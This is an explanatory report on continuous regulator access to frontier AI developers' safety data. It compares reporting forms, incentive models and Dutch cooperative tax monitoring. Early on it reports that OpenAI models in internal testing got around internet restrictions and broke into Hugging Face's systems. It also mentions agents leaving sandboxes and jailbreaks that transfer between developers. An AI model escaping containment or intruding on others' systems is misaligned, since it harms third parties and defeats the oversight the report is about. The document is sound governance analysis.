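# Continuous regulator access to AI developers' safety data, and the capacity regulators need first

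## What continuous access is and how it differs from reports and audits

Continuous access is a standing arrangement under which an authority receives, or can look up, a firm's safety information as it arises. Under most regulation, the authority gets information less often, when the firm files a scheduled report or answers an official's question. Tax authorities, bank supervisors, nuclear inspectors and aviation regulators have all built arrangements closer to continuous access. Researchers and officials now discuss whether something similar could work for frontier developers, the companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

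The case for continuous access is mostly about timing. A frontier developer trains a model over weeks or months, tests it along the way, and often uses it internally before releasing it. A regulator that waits for the release may learn of a danger only after it has caused harm. In 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show how little outsiders see of a developer's internal practices.

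### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

The most basic item is the result of an evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Developers can run evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and again before release, when outside testers may also try to make the model misbehave. Several developers have set capability thresholds in advance, in areas such as biology or hacking, and promise stronger precautions if a model reaches them. An evaluation can therefore produce an alarming result months before anyone outside the company uses the model.

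More information comes from internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes models that can read the company's code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The developer holds logs of what these models did, alarms from its monitoring software, and records of safeguard failures, such as a filter that let a dangerous answer through or an AI agent that left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some of these failures are safety incidents, events in which a model or a failed safeguard caused harm or came close to it. A developer can most easily keep quiet about near misses, the incidents that came close to harm but caused none.

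Once a model is on the market, users complain about it, academics test it and competitors analyze it, whether or not the developer cooperates. Models deployed only inside the company get no such outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, let alone what those systems can do. They base this on a close reading of American and European rules, which shows what the law lets regulators see but not how much companies disclose voluntarily.

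Proposals to close this gap began with lists of what to report. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) named registration and reporting requirements as one building block of a future regime. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly at Google DeepMind, specified what developers would report and to whom. Information on training runs, data and computing power would go only to governments, because competitors could exploit it. Evaluation results, incidents, near misses and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that filed their own reports. The proposal included near misses because existing collections left them out. The AI Incident Database, for example, held more than 2,000 reports, but only of tangible harms from deployed systems. Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should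 report a set number of days before release or when a model reaches a threshold, and whether governments should receive reports sooner than other developers.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with governments the details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposed that, before a large training run, they disclose the planned dates, the expected computing power, a description of the data, the capability level they expected, whether the model would approach a risk threshold, and which teams would test it and for how long. Computing power, data and duration together give a rough forecast of capability, which can be used to check a developer's own prediction, for example when it announces an enormous run but expects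 a modest model. Belfield expects the burden to be light because companies already hold all of this information, though several items are commercially sensitive and might have to go to governments only. For the training period itself, the list covers how a company will monitor capabilities but not what the monitoring finds, which continuous access would add.

### Cooperative compliance, horizontal monitoring and supervision

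Continuous access only gives the regulator a flow of information. The wider relationship between the regulator and the firm determines why the firm would agree to access and what the regulator may do with what it learns.

In cooperative compliance, a firm discloses risks early and keeps sound internal controls, and the authority responds with quick, predictable decisions and lighter checking. The term comes from tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates much international tax policy, adopted it in 2013 to replace "enhanced relationship". The OECD's *Co-operative Compliance* stressed a firm's control framework, meaning its internal procedures for finding, recording and managing risks, because this framework gives the authority an objective basis for trust. The OECD's shortest description of the arrangement, quoted by the business association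 ICC India, is "transparency in exchange for certainty".

Horizontal monitoring is the Dutch and Austrian name for cooperative compliance in tax. Dutch inspectors shift their attention from the finished tax return to the procedures that produce it, and discuss doubtful transactions with the company beforehand, as Huiskers-Stoop and Gribnau (2019), in *Cooperative Compliance and the Dutch Horizontal Monitoring Model*, explain. Companies join by choice. The inspectors keep their ordinary powers to demand documents, audit and punish, and hold them in reserve while the company cooperates. (A horizontal examination, a term from bank supervision, is a different thing: a review of one issue across several firms at once.)

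Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by two legal powers, broad rights to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level, and can then give informal advice, demand changes, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. For frontier AI, Wills proposes that legislators forbid training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision. Discretion is attractive because nobody can write detailed rules today that will fit the models of two years from now. Wills concedes that it also risks arbitrary decisions and regulatory capture, in which an authority tends to serve the interests of the firms it oversees instead of the public's.

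Horizontal monitoring is voluntary for companies, unlike bank supervision. In practice the two models overlap. Dutch companies cooperate knowing that the authorities also have compulsory powers, and Wills expects a developer that is open with its supervisor to receive lighter supervision in return.

Under self-regulation, the developer writes its own safety rules and judges whether it has kept them. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as one in which companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims.

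A one-off audit brings in an outsider, but only for a limited time. Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily throughout February and connects to new tools. By March, the assessment may no longer match the system.

Pre-release approval lets an authority decide whether a model can be released, which continuous access alone does not. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the 2023 proposal, raised licensing as a possibility. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a planned review of new models to the approval of medicines, according to a newsletter by Jordamøn (2026), *LLMs on Lockdown*. But approval applies only at release, so it doesn't cover a model that stays inside the company. A government could combine the two, and an authority that had followed a model since training would probably need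 less time to decide.

### The scale of access, followed through one case

Suppose a developer starts training a model in week 1. In week 3 it tests a checkpoint, and the model crosses the developer's own threshold for dangerous skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Training continues. Engineers start using the model internally in week 10, and the company releases it in week 20.

The table shows when a regulator would learn of the week-3 result under six forms of access. The case and its intervals are invented: quarterly reports arrive two weeks after the quarter ends, meetings take place every four weeks, and staff with a right to search the developer's records do so every two weeks.

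| Form of access | What the regulator sees | Who selects the information | When the week-3 result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reports | Failures of the kinds listed in law | Legislators write the list; the developer judges whether an event fits it | Week 20, if the release documents mention it; week 3 or 4 if the list includes passed thresholds |
| Periodic reports | A summary of the past quarter | The developer | Between weeks 5 and 17 |
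| Regular meetings | Prepared updates and answers to questions | Both sides, through the agenda | Between weeks 3 and 7, if someone raises it |
| Standing right to look things up | Any record within the agreed systems | The regulator | Between weeks 3 and 5 |
| Automated data feed | Fixed fields, such as test, score and threshold | Both sides, in advance | Week 3 |
| Staff on site | Records, conversations and plans for coming tests | The regulator, within its terms of access | Week 3, with notice that the test is coming |

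Event reporting works poorly here because most lists of reportable events are based on harm, and a test result harms nobody. If the model had caused an incident during internal use in week 12, the developer would have had to report it within 72 hours or 15 days under the two American state laws that Kwon and Casper examined. The regulator would then know about the incident but not about the nine weeks before it. As one remedy, Kwon and Casper suggest letting certain capabilities alone trigger an assessment. That would bring the date forward to week 3 or 4, although the developer would still run the test and read the score.

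A periodic report arrives whether or not anything has gone wrong, but its weakness is that the developer writes it. The quarterly filings on internal use under the same state laws are summaries without the underlying evaluation data. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully state that it had found increased cyber capabilities and had responded according to its safety policy. An official reading this in week 17 could not tell how far above the threshold the model had scored or whether the response was any good.

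Officials can ask questions in meetings, but they have to ask the right question of someone who knows the answer, and they may have to wait for the next meeting to do it. Dutch companies in horizontal monitoring generally meet their tax inspectors every month, according to a presentation published by BRITACOM, a forum of tax administrations. A four-week delay is tolerable in tax, but less so when a developer can retrain a model in days.

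A standing right to look things up lets the regulator, rather than the developer, choose what the regulator sees. This goes further than the familiar power to demand documents, which is of little use to officials who don't know a document exists. For this reason, Kwon and Casper expect that power to go unused for internal systems. The right to look things up adds little to it unless there is a searchable register of every evaluation, where staff could come across the week-3 result without suspecting it beforehand.

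An automated feed removes the delay and standardizes the format. It could deliver a test score within minutes, but not an engineer's remark that the test was too easy or that the next checkpoint looked worse. The regulator also needs someone who understands what the score means. Kwon and Casper identify this need for technical expertise and the burden on companies as the main drawbacks of ongoing oversight.

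Staff on site can hear what engineers say in passing. Charnock and colleagues, who write about private evaluators, argue that people working on site can follow up unexpected findings more easily and examine sensitive systems under tighter physical security than a remote connection allows. The terms of access matter more than where staff work. Charnock and colleagues would have developers give evaluators anything further they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

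By comparison, an audit or approval procedure that opened four weeks before release would uncover the result in week 16, six weeks after the engineers had started to use the model. No form of access can reveal a result that the developer never produced. If the company had skipped the test in week 3, or run it carelessly and recorded a low score, even a perfect feed would have given the regulator no result or a misleadingly low one. To find that error, someone has to be able to demand a second test or run one.

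### Who receives the information

Kolt and colleagues listed four qualities that a government recipient needs: information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The bodies that now deal with frontier developers differ widely in how much of each they have.

A regulator with legal powers can order a developer to hand over information and penalise a refusal. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Before then, it relied on developers to offer access voluntarily. OpenAI did so for its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Even with legal powers, a supervisor still relies on the laboratory for the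 expertise to interpret what it sees, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, and the people qualified to do the work have often worked for a laboratory or soon will.

A government testing institute has the technical staff but lacks the power to compel developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both work through voluntary agreements with developers. These can provide more access than a statute does. The British institute tested Mythos directly when the Commission could not, and by May 2026 CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. But the developer or its home government can cut off access. In September 2026 the British institute wrote that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test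 latest AI models, minister says*. An institute that saw the week-3 result could confirm it with its own tests and warn ministers, but it could not order the developer to stop. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. This seems too strong, since a government can act on a warning by other means.

A private evaluator works on terms agreed with the developer. The private evaluator with the closest access is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who can use a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee can. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little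 weight. Whether a government hears of the findings depends on the contract. Charnock and colleagues describe options for handling a serious finding that range from having no formal procedure, to telling a senior employee or the board, to telling a government body. They recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and would go to government only if the company's own channels had failed. Under those terms, an embedded evaluator could know of the week-3 result in week 3, while a regulator with no channel of its own might not learn of it until the public report in week 16.

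## Theory: when developers have reason to share bad results early

Nearly every form of access depends on what the developer chooses to test, write down and pass on. A regulator therefore needs to know when a company gains more by disclosing a bad result than by withholding it. Legal scholars and game theorists have studied this question in other industries for decades, and their answer depends heavily on how capable the regulator is.

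### The argument for supervising frontier developers

Supervision gives officials wide discretion, sometimes with little accountability. Wills therefore sets a strict test for it in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full 2025 article behind the shorter essay. Governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier AI meets this test, because no other form of regulation would both reduce the risks and leave room for innovation. Whether supervision could achieve the goal depends on the supervisor's staff, who must be able to interpret evaluation results before they can act on them.

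In an essay that builds on Wills, Bennett asks why only banking and nuclear power have supervisors who follow individual firms all year round. Firms in these industries can game fixed rules, outsiders struggle to understand them, and their condition can worsen quickly. Their failures also do great damage, and there are few enough firms for a regulator to watch each one closely. Bennett finds the same features in frontier AI, but acknowledges that banking and nuclear power may owe their regimes partly to political history and public fear, in which case AI's resemblance to them proves little.

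The premise about gaming is plausible, although Bennett is unsure whether AI is especially prone to it. The more predictable a report is, the more easily a company can prepare for it without becoming any safer. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that they date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They would start with broad principles under close oversight and add rules as knowledge improves. But companies can game requirements even under supervision. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) recounts how supervised banks chose favourable assumptions when they calculated their own risk levels. Regulators responded with a fixed rule that a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets can't count for less than 72.5% of the figure that a standard method gives.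 Some fixed rules therefore seem necessary even when supervisors have discretion to apply broad principles.

Complexity is a good reason to assign officials to one company for years, because they need time to learn how its systems and people work. But it also makes their work harder. Bennett concedes that supervisors can't read everything and rely on the company to sort its own information, which gives the company opportunities to hide things. Speed is a reason for continuous access, since Bennett expects the worst dangers to arise during development, between any fixed inspection dates. But receiving a result immediately helps a regulator little if it then needs three months to decide what the result means.

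Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least roughly as large as those of banking and nuclear power, while Wills calls many of the most serious ones speculative for now. This uncertainty is a better reason to collect information than to halt a company's work, because a government can stop collecting information if the risks turn out to be small. Under Wills's similar approach, supervisors would begin by gathering reports and spreading good practice, and would delay releases only if they identified serious risks.

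The number of firms is easier to check. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier, compared with 54 American nuclear plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest supervision. The count could rise as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce, and a regulator might then have to supervise some developers less closely than others.

Bennett also considers the objection that AI has no agreed equivalent of the risk measures used in banking and nuclear power. Banks calculate value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will only rarely exceed, and nuclear operators calculate core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Bennett replies that the lack of such a measure strengthens the case for flexible supervision. This is a sound reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, because a rule needs a number to refer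 to. But without a measure, a supervisor will struggle to defend an order to delay a release, and a developer can't predict what would lead to one. The objection therefore weakens the case for giving supervisors wide discretion over how to act on safety data, but not the case for giving them access to it.

### Cooperation first, with sanctions in reserve

Responsive regulation is the best-known theory of how to combine trust and force. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) draws on game theory and on studies of regulators around the world to argue for mixing persuasion with sanctions. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that the regulator works its way up an "enforcement pyramid", starting at the wide base by talking to the company and appealing to its sense of social responsibility, and using coercion only as a last resort. Tit-for-tat means cooperating with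 a company while it cooperates, punishing it when it stops, and forgiving it when it cooperates again.

For a frontier developer, the steps might run from an informal question to a written warning, an order to repeat a test, a fine, a delayed release and finally the loss of a licence. Most cases should end at the early steps, but only because the developer believes the regulator would take the later ones. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* calls the ideal agency a "Benign Big Gun", which can rely on persuasion because it has a severe penalty available and, just as important, a range of milder ones. If a regulator could only talk or revoke a licence, and government departments relied on the developer's models every day, the developer would probably guess that its licence was safe and take the talk less seriously. A moderate fine that the regulator is willing to impose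 encourages more candour than a drastic penalty it would never use.

Scholz, in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used a game-theoretic model to identify three conditions for this kind of cooperation. The regulator must retaliate and forgive, the sanctions and their costs must suit the available methods of enforcement and evasion, and firms must care enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains of evasion. The last condition is doubtful for frontier AI, because a developer that expects the next model to decide its place in the market may value a month's lead more than years of good relations with a regulator.

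Moving up the pyramid also takes time. In the earlier 20-week example, seven weeks passed between the alarming test and internal use, so a regulator that needs a month for each step could have taken only one step before internal use began. It would need the power to skip steps when a result is alarming enough.

### A worked disclosure decision

A simple calculation applies these ideas to a single bad result. The figures are illustrative, although the two fines roughly match ceilings in European and Californian law. Suppose disclosing the result delays a release and costs the developer $20m. Disclosure also saves $5m, because the developer learns sooner what the regulator will accept and avoids redoing work. The net cost of disclosure is $15m.

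If the developer conceals the result, it avoids this cost but risks a fine. Call the fine F and the chance that the regulator discovers the concealment and imposes the fine p. The expected cost of concealment is p × F. A developer that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, discloses if

15 ≤ p × F (in millions of dollars).

With a fine of $600m (3% of a $20bn turnover), p must be at least 2.5%. With a fine of $1m, no value of p is high enough, because even a developer certain of being caught would save $14m by concealing the result.

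Disclosure may also trigger a penalty, such as a fine for having crossed the threshold or costly new duties. If this penalty is $30m, candour costs $45m and p must reach 7.5% for disclosure to pay. Even if a developer caught concealing the result had to pay the same $30m on top of its fine, the required p would fall only to about 7.1%. If the penalty for an honest report equals the fine for concealment, disclosure never pays.

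| Illustrative case | Net cost of disclosure | Fine for concealment | Lowest p at which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $15m | $600m | 2.5% |
| Low fine | $15m | $1m | None |
| Disclosure sets off a $30m penalty | $45m | $600m | 7.5% |
| Disclosure sets off a $600m penalty | $615m | $600m | None |
| Close race, where delay costs $200m | $195m | $600m | 32.5% |
| Quick regulator, where delay costs $8m | $3m | $600m | 0.5% |

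A regulator can't remove every cost of reporting bad results, because if a model is dangerous, the purpose of disclosure is to delay it. But the regulator can separate precautions from punishment by responding to honest reports with safeguards or further tests, and fining developers only for concealment. It can also decide quickly. In the last row of the table, a fast decision cuts the cost of delay to $8m and the required p to a fifth of its starting value.

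The $5m benefit likewise depends on the regulator being able to give a clear answer. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has complained that nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared under an officially voluntary American testing programme. Under such a programme, a developer that disclosed early would face delay without gaining certainty, so it would not get the $5m benefit.

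The chance of detection depends even more directly on the regulator's capacity. Suppose the concealed result is in one of 400 evaluation records that officials have the right to search, and they have time to study 20, chosen at random. They have a 5% chance of opening the right one. If they recognise its importance 40% of the time, and always impose the fine when they do, p is 2%, and the developer keeps quiet. Enough extra staff to study 30 records would raise p to 3%, as would better training that let officials recognise the problem 60% of the time. Either change would make disclosure the cheaper choice without changing the law or the fine.

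Since only the product p × F matters, a legislator could in theory raise the fine instead of spending money on inspectors. A fine of $6bn would lower the required p to 0.25%. But a regulator may hesitate to impose such a fine, and courts may reduce it. If officials imposed the $600m fine in only one proven case out of ten, they would have to discover a quarter of all concealed results to have the same effect. This supports the pyramid's emphasis on sanctions that a regulator will actually use.

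### When the regulator has no reason to enforce

The disclosure calculation takes the regulator's effort as given. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, ask why a regulator would make the effort at all. They use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy others who are doing better, so the model doesn't have to assume that anyone is fully rational or well informed. The model has three populations. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Each round involves one user, one developer and one regulator.

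Following the rules costs a developer c. A developer that breaks them faces a penalty u, but only if a user has adopted the system and the regulator enforces. If x is the share of users who adopt and z is the share of regulators who enforce, a developer does better by complying when u × x × z is greater than c. Alalawi and colleagues often set the penalty at 1.5 and the cost at 0.5, so if every user adopts, complying is better when more than a third of regulators enforce. In this model, a regulator that enforces catches every violator, so weak detection appears only as a higher cost of enforcement.

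The regulators' own incentives undo this, because they receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, and enforcement costs them money. They are therefore always better off not enforcing, and developers learn that they can break the rules, however severe the penalty is on paper. Users still adopt AI if even unsafe AI benefits them on balance, and stay away if it harms them.

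One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues test is to reward regulators for each violator they catch. This can produce a cycle. Violations make enforcement profitable, so regulators enforce the rules and developers comply. Regulators then have nobody left to catch, so they stop enforcing and violations return. The danger seems realistic for a safety agency whose budget depends on visible failures, and it is a reason to fund the agency for the checks it does rather than the offences it finds.

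The other remedy lets users see which regulators do their job and withhold their trust from the rest. A regulator that neglects its job then loses its funding. When enforcement cost 0.5 and the funding was worth 4, this remedy could produce safe development, effective regulation and full trust. When enforcement cost 5, more than the funding, the remedy was not enough, and adoption fell where even unsafe AI had some value. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should invest in their own capacity to assess AI, which means competing with developers for the same experts and computing power.

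The setup suits private auditors better than public agencies. The simulations use 100 regulators who imitate one another, while a frontier developer may face one agency with a budget set by legislators. The model also covers compliance in general, without a separate decision about whether to disclose. It supports the more modest claim that a legal power to punish has little effect if the regulator can't afford to use it or gains nothing by using it.

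### What the calculations leave out

Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure. Customers, investors and staff may punish a developer more harshly than any regulator would if a concealed result leaks. They may also react badly to an honest report, so a developer has more reason to disclose if it trusts the regulator to keep the report confidential.

Professional norms matter too. A safety engineer may report a bad result because it is the right thing to do, without considering the expected penalty, p × F. In Braithwaite's view, theories of rational calculation and theories of moral motivation agreed on the value of tit-for-tat enforcement. Responsive regulation therefore does not depend on companies being purely selfish.

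Employees may also report wrongdoing that their company conceals, which raises the chance of detection without adding inspectors. If inspection alone would uncover a concealed result 2% of the time, and an employee would independently report it 3% of the time, the combined chance of detection is just under 5%, which is enough to make disclosure the company's better option in the starting case.

The most serious omission is incidents the developer has not noticed. A fine for concealment may even discourage testing, since a developer that never runs a test has no result to hide. This strengthens the case for letting regulators require tests or run their own.

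Theory can show which way each incentive pushes, but not how strongly. It can also rule out some arrangements, such as relying on a fine smaller than what a developer loses by disclosing bad results. The figures for delay, certainty and detection are assumptions, and only experience with real companies can show whether firms weigh these factors in this way.

### Covering companies instead of models

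A law that applies only to models with dangerous properties can penalise candour, because a developer that finds and reports such a property becomes subject to all of the law's requirements. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a law would discourage developers from investigating, analysing and disclosing the dangers of their own models.

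They propose instead that the law cover companies, for example any company that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. A bad test result would then not affect whether the company is covered. This removes the part of the penalty for disclosure that comes from falling under the law, but not the part that comes from delay.

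Most proposals have used a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, typically 10^26 operations. This doesn't penalise developers for candour, but Ball and Ramakrishnan find it a poor guide to danger. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing power that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Developers could exploit each of these decisions to stay just under the threshold.

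Company-based coverage also suits the information that continuous access is meant to deliver. Some risks, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems, don't belong to any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. Under this approach, nobody would have to settle whether an update created a "new model".

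Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two main objections. The first is that a developer might split its work among several subsidiaries that each stay below the spending threshold. But courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be obvious. The second, more worrying objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

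Coverage can also combine both approaches. Under *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US Congress, licensed outside bodies would assess the safety frameworks and governance of "very large" developers as companies. Coverage would still start with a model, because anyone who trains one with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

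### Early warning across the sector

A regulator that follows each company separately can still miss a danger the companies share. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that someone discovers at one developer and that also works on similar systems elsewhere. The first developer has little financial reason to warn the others, because it doesn't count the harm they would avoid when it decides whether to disclose.

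Mehta's proposal covers the systems developers use internally. Company evaluators, outside testers and government partners would send structured reports to a government coordinator, which would pass them to working groups on hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would agree on its emergency measures in advance. The coordinator would also look for patterns, such as the same kind of jailbreak succeeding at two companies or several developers crossing a danger threshold in the same period.

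The second part of the proposal links precautions to three measures, on the model of the capital that banks must hold against risk:

- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, for how independently the model can act and how many systems and users it can reach.
- Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with an ordinary user's access.
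- The alignment robustness score records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A worse profile would bring tighter isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Requirements would also become stricter across the sector when capabilities advanced quickly, and relax when progress slowed.

This design again penalises candour, because a developer that reports a leap in capability can expect stricter controls. Mehta recognises that developers might conceal progress or race to reach a milestone before the rules tighten, and proposes tightening the rules gradually based on past measurements, with strong audit powers and penalties for misreporting. Developers could also game the measures, for instance by understating how far a model can reach, so Mehta proposes that trained evaluators assign the factors from standard tables and that auditors check them. All of this requires a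 regulator with considerable technical skill.

Mehta identifies several limits to the comparison with banking. Capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can add up, and no market continuously prices a developer's risk. Capabilities can change within weeks, while credit cycles last for years. A central bank can lend to a failing bank, but no institution can offer a similar rescue once a misaligned system has spread. The paper contains no experiments, and its weights are placeholders that a trial would have to calibrate. Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot because neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agencies proposed as coordinator, has a mandate to require such reports.

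## Surveys and evaluations: cooperative tax programmes

The calculations in the previous section used invented figures and suggested that a company discloses more readily when the authority answers quickly and clearly. Cooperative tax programmes provide some real measurements. The Netherlands has run one since 2005, and Austria tested one from 2011. Surveys in the two countries have covered more than a thousand companies and other large organisations.

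The OECD sums up the bargain behind these programmes as "transparency in exchange for certainty". A company discloses doubtful items that inspectors might never have noticed, and the authority tells it early what it owes. The authority learns of these items without having to search for them, but in practice it gives up the option of objecting years later.

### How Dutch horizontal monitoring works

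Suppose a Dutch manufacturer plans to sell a patent to its own foreign subsidiary. The tax depends on the price, and no outside buyer has set one. Under traditional supervision, the manufacturer picks a price, files its return and may learn only years later that an inspector disagrees. Horizontal monitoring lets the manufacturer and the tax authority settle the price in advance.

**Entry.** Tax officials first consider how open a company is, how well it works with inspectors and how good its internal controls are. The company and the tax authority then sign a covenant that commits both to trust, mutual understanding and transparency. The programme is unusually broad, since companies with a turnover of little more than €10m can qualify. Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative compliance programmes*, put the number of eligible organisations at about 8,500 and the share that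 had joined at about 18%. The programme has no specific basis in statute. Huiskers-Stoop (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Horizontal Tax Monitoring*, classifies the covenant as a private contract, which means that either side could ask a civil court to enforce promises that go beyond tax law.

A **tax control framework** is a company's control framework applied to tax. In the example, someone has to know that the sale is coming, recognise that the price raises a tax question and tell the tax department in time. A good framework includes a list of tax risks that staff update every year, written procedures that mention those risks, and regular checks that the controls work. A company can join a cooperative programme with an unfinished framework if it agrees to improve it.

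**Disclosure.** The manufacturer describes the planned sale, the price and its reasoning before it files its return. Companies in the programme are expected to raise every issue on which they and the authority might interpret the law differently (Goslinga, Siglé and Veldhuizen, 2019, *Cooperative compliance, tax control frameworks and perceived certainty about the tax position*).

The authority tells the company in advance how it would tax the sale. The covenant obliges the authority to answer questions about the facts as well as the law. But Huiskers-Stoop points out that a company can't appeal directly against an answer it dislikes. The company has to go ahead with the plan and object to the resulting tax assessment. If it drops the plan because of the answer, it has nothing to object to.

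**Later checks.** Inspectors then rely largely on the company's framework and, in principle, spare it long audits after the event.

Aggressive tax planning can end the covenant and return the company to ordinary supervision. Membership can also make a fine more likely, because members promise to disclose relevant issues. If a member deliberately withholds one and pays too little tax as a result, officials may consider it culpable even where they would not blame a company outside the programme.

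The authority worked out most of this as it went along. It began with a pilot of about twenty very large businesses and signed its first covenants with medium-sized companies in 2008. At first it looked for companies that already had their tax affairs fully under control. After a review in 2009, it decided that a willingness to improve was in principle enough, if it had good reason to trust the company. At the end of that year it opened the programme to all of the roughly 10,000 medium-sized companies, without a separate evaluation. Small firms were too numerous for individual covenants, so the authority made agreements with accountants and tax advisers, who were to assure the quality of their clients' returns. By the end of 2011, 161 of these advisers had brought in 33,462 businesses.

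The programme kept changing, and by 2014 the authority had a single category of 8,558 large organisations, though it supervised the 81 largest somewhat differently. Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues also cite 2017 research by De Widt suggesting that political and social pressure had changed how officials dealt with companies and slowed the answers that the programme had promised to give quickly.

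### The Stevens Committee's evaluation

In November 2011 the Dutch state secretary for finance appointed the Committee Horizontal Monitoring Tax and Customs Administration, usually called the Stevens Committee after its chairman, Leo Stevens. Its report, *Tax supervision* (2012), is the broadest public evaluation of the programme's early years. The committee read policy documents and held round-table discussions with companies, advisers, academics and tax officials. It interviewed nine other Dutch supervisory bodies, including the central bank, and studied similar programmes abroad. An open internet consultation drew 55 responses. The committee commissioned a survey of more than 3,500 tax officials, and over 60% replied.

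These methods are good at finding where a programme causes trouble for the people who run it or take part in it, but they can't show what companies would have done without it. The committee was also not entirely independent, since one of its five members worked for both the tax authority and a university.

The committee supported horizontal monitoring for large and especially very large companies. It was much less confident about small ones, and concluded that the authority had underestimated the complications of extending the programme to them. In 2012 there were 2,562 very large organisations, which accounted for more than half of the state's revenue from taxes and contributions, and about 1.5 million small businesses. An inspector can get to know a very large company, but for small businesses the authority had to trust an adviser's opinion of a company it had never met.

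The committee mainly criticised officials for running the programme largely on intuition. Information systems did not adequately support the choice of supervisory tools or the measurement of effects and efficiency. Inspectors need to know what a company has disclosed, what earlier checks found and how similar companies behave before they can decide whether it needs a conversation, a review of its controls or a full audit. The authority needs the same information from before each company joined to learn whether the programme works. The committee wanted "justifiable trust", meaning trust officials can support with evidence, and it regarded ordinary enforcement as a condition for cooperative enforcement.

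The missing measurements also left untested one of the programme's main promises, that lighter checks on cooperative companies would free inspectors for riskier ones. According to Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues, neither the committee nor De Widt could establish that this had happened, partly because inspectors were busy helping applicants reach the entry standard. A cooperative programme may therefore need more staff in its first years than the system it replaces.

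### Certainty for the company

If the bargain works as intended, companies that want certainty should invest in their control frameworks, and those with better frameworks should feel more certain. Goslinga, Siglé and Veldhuizen tested both links in two surveys and report the results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.3 means that when one measure is one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, the other tends to be 0.3 standard deviations higher, with the remaining factors in the model held equal.

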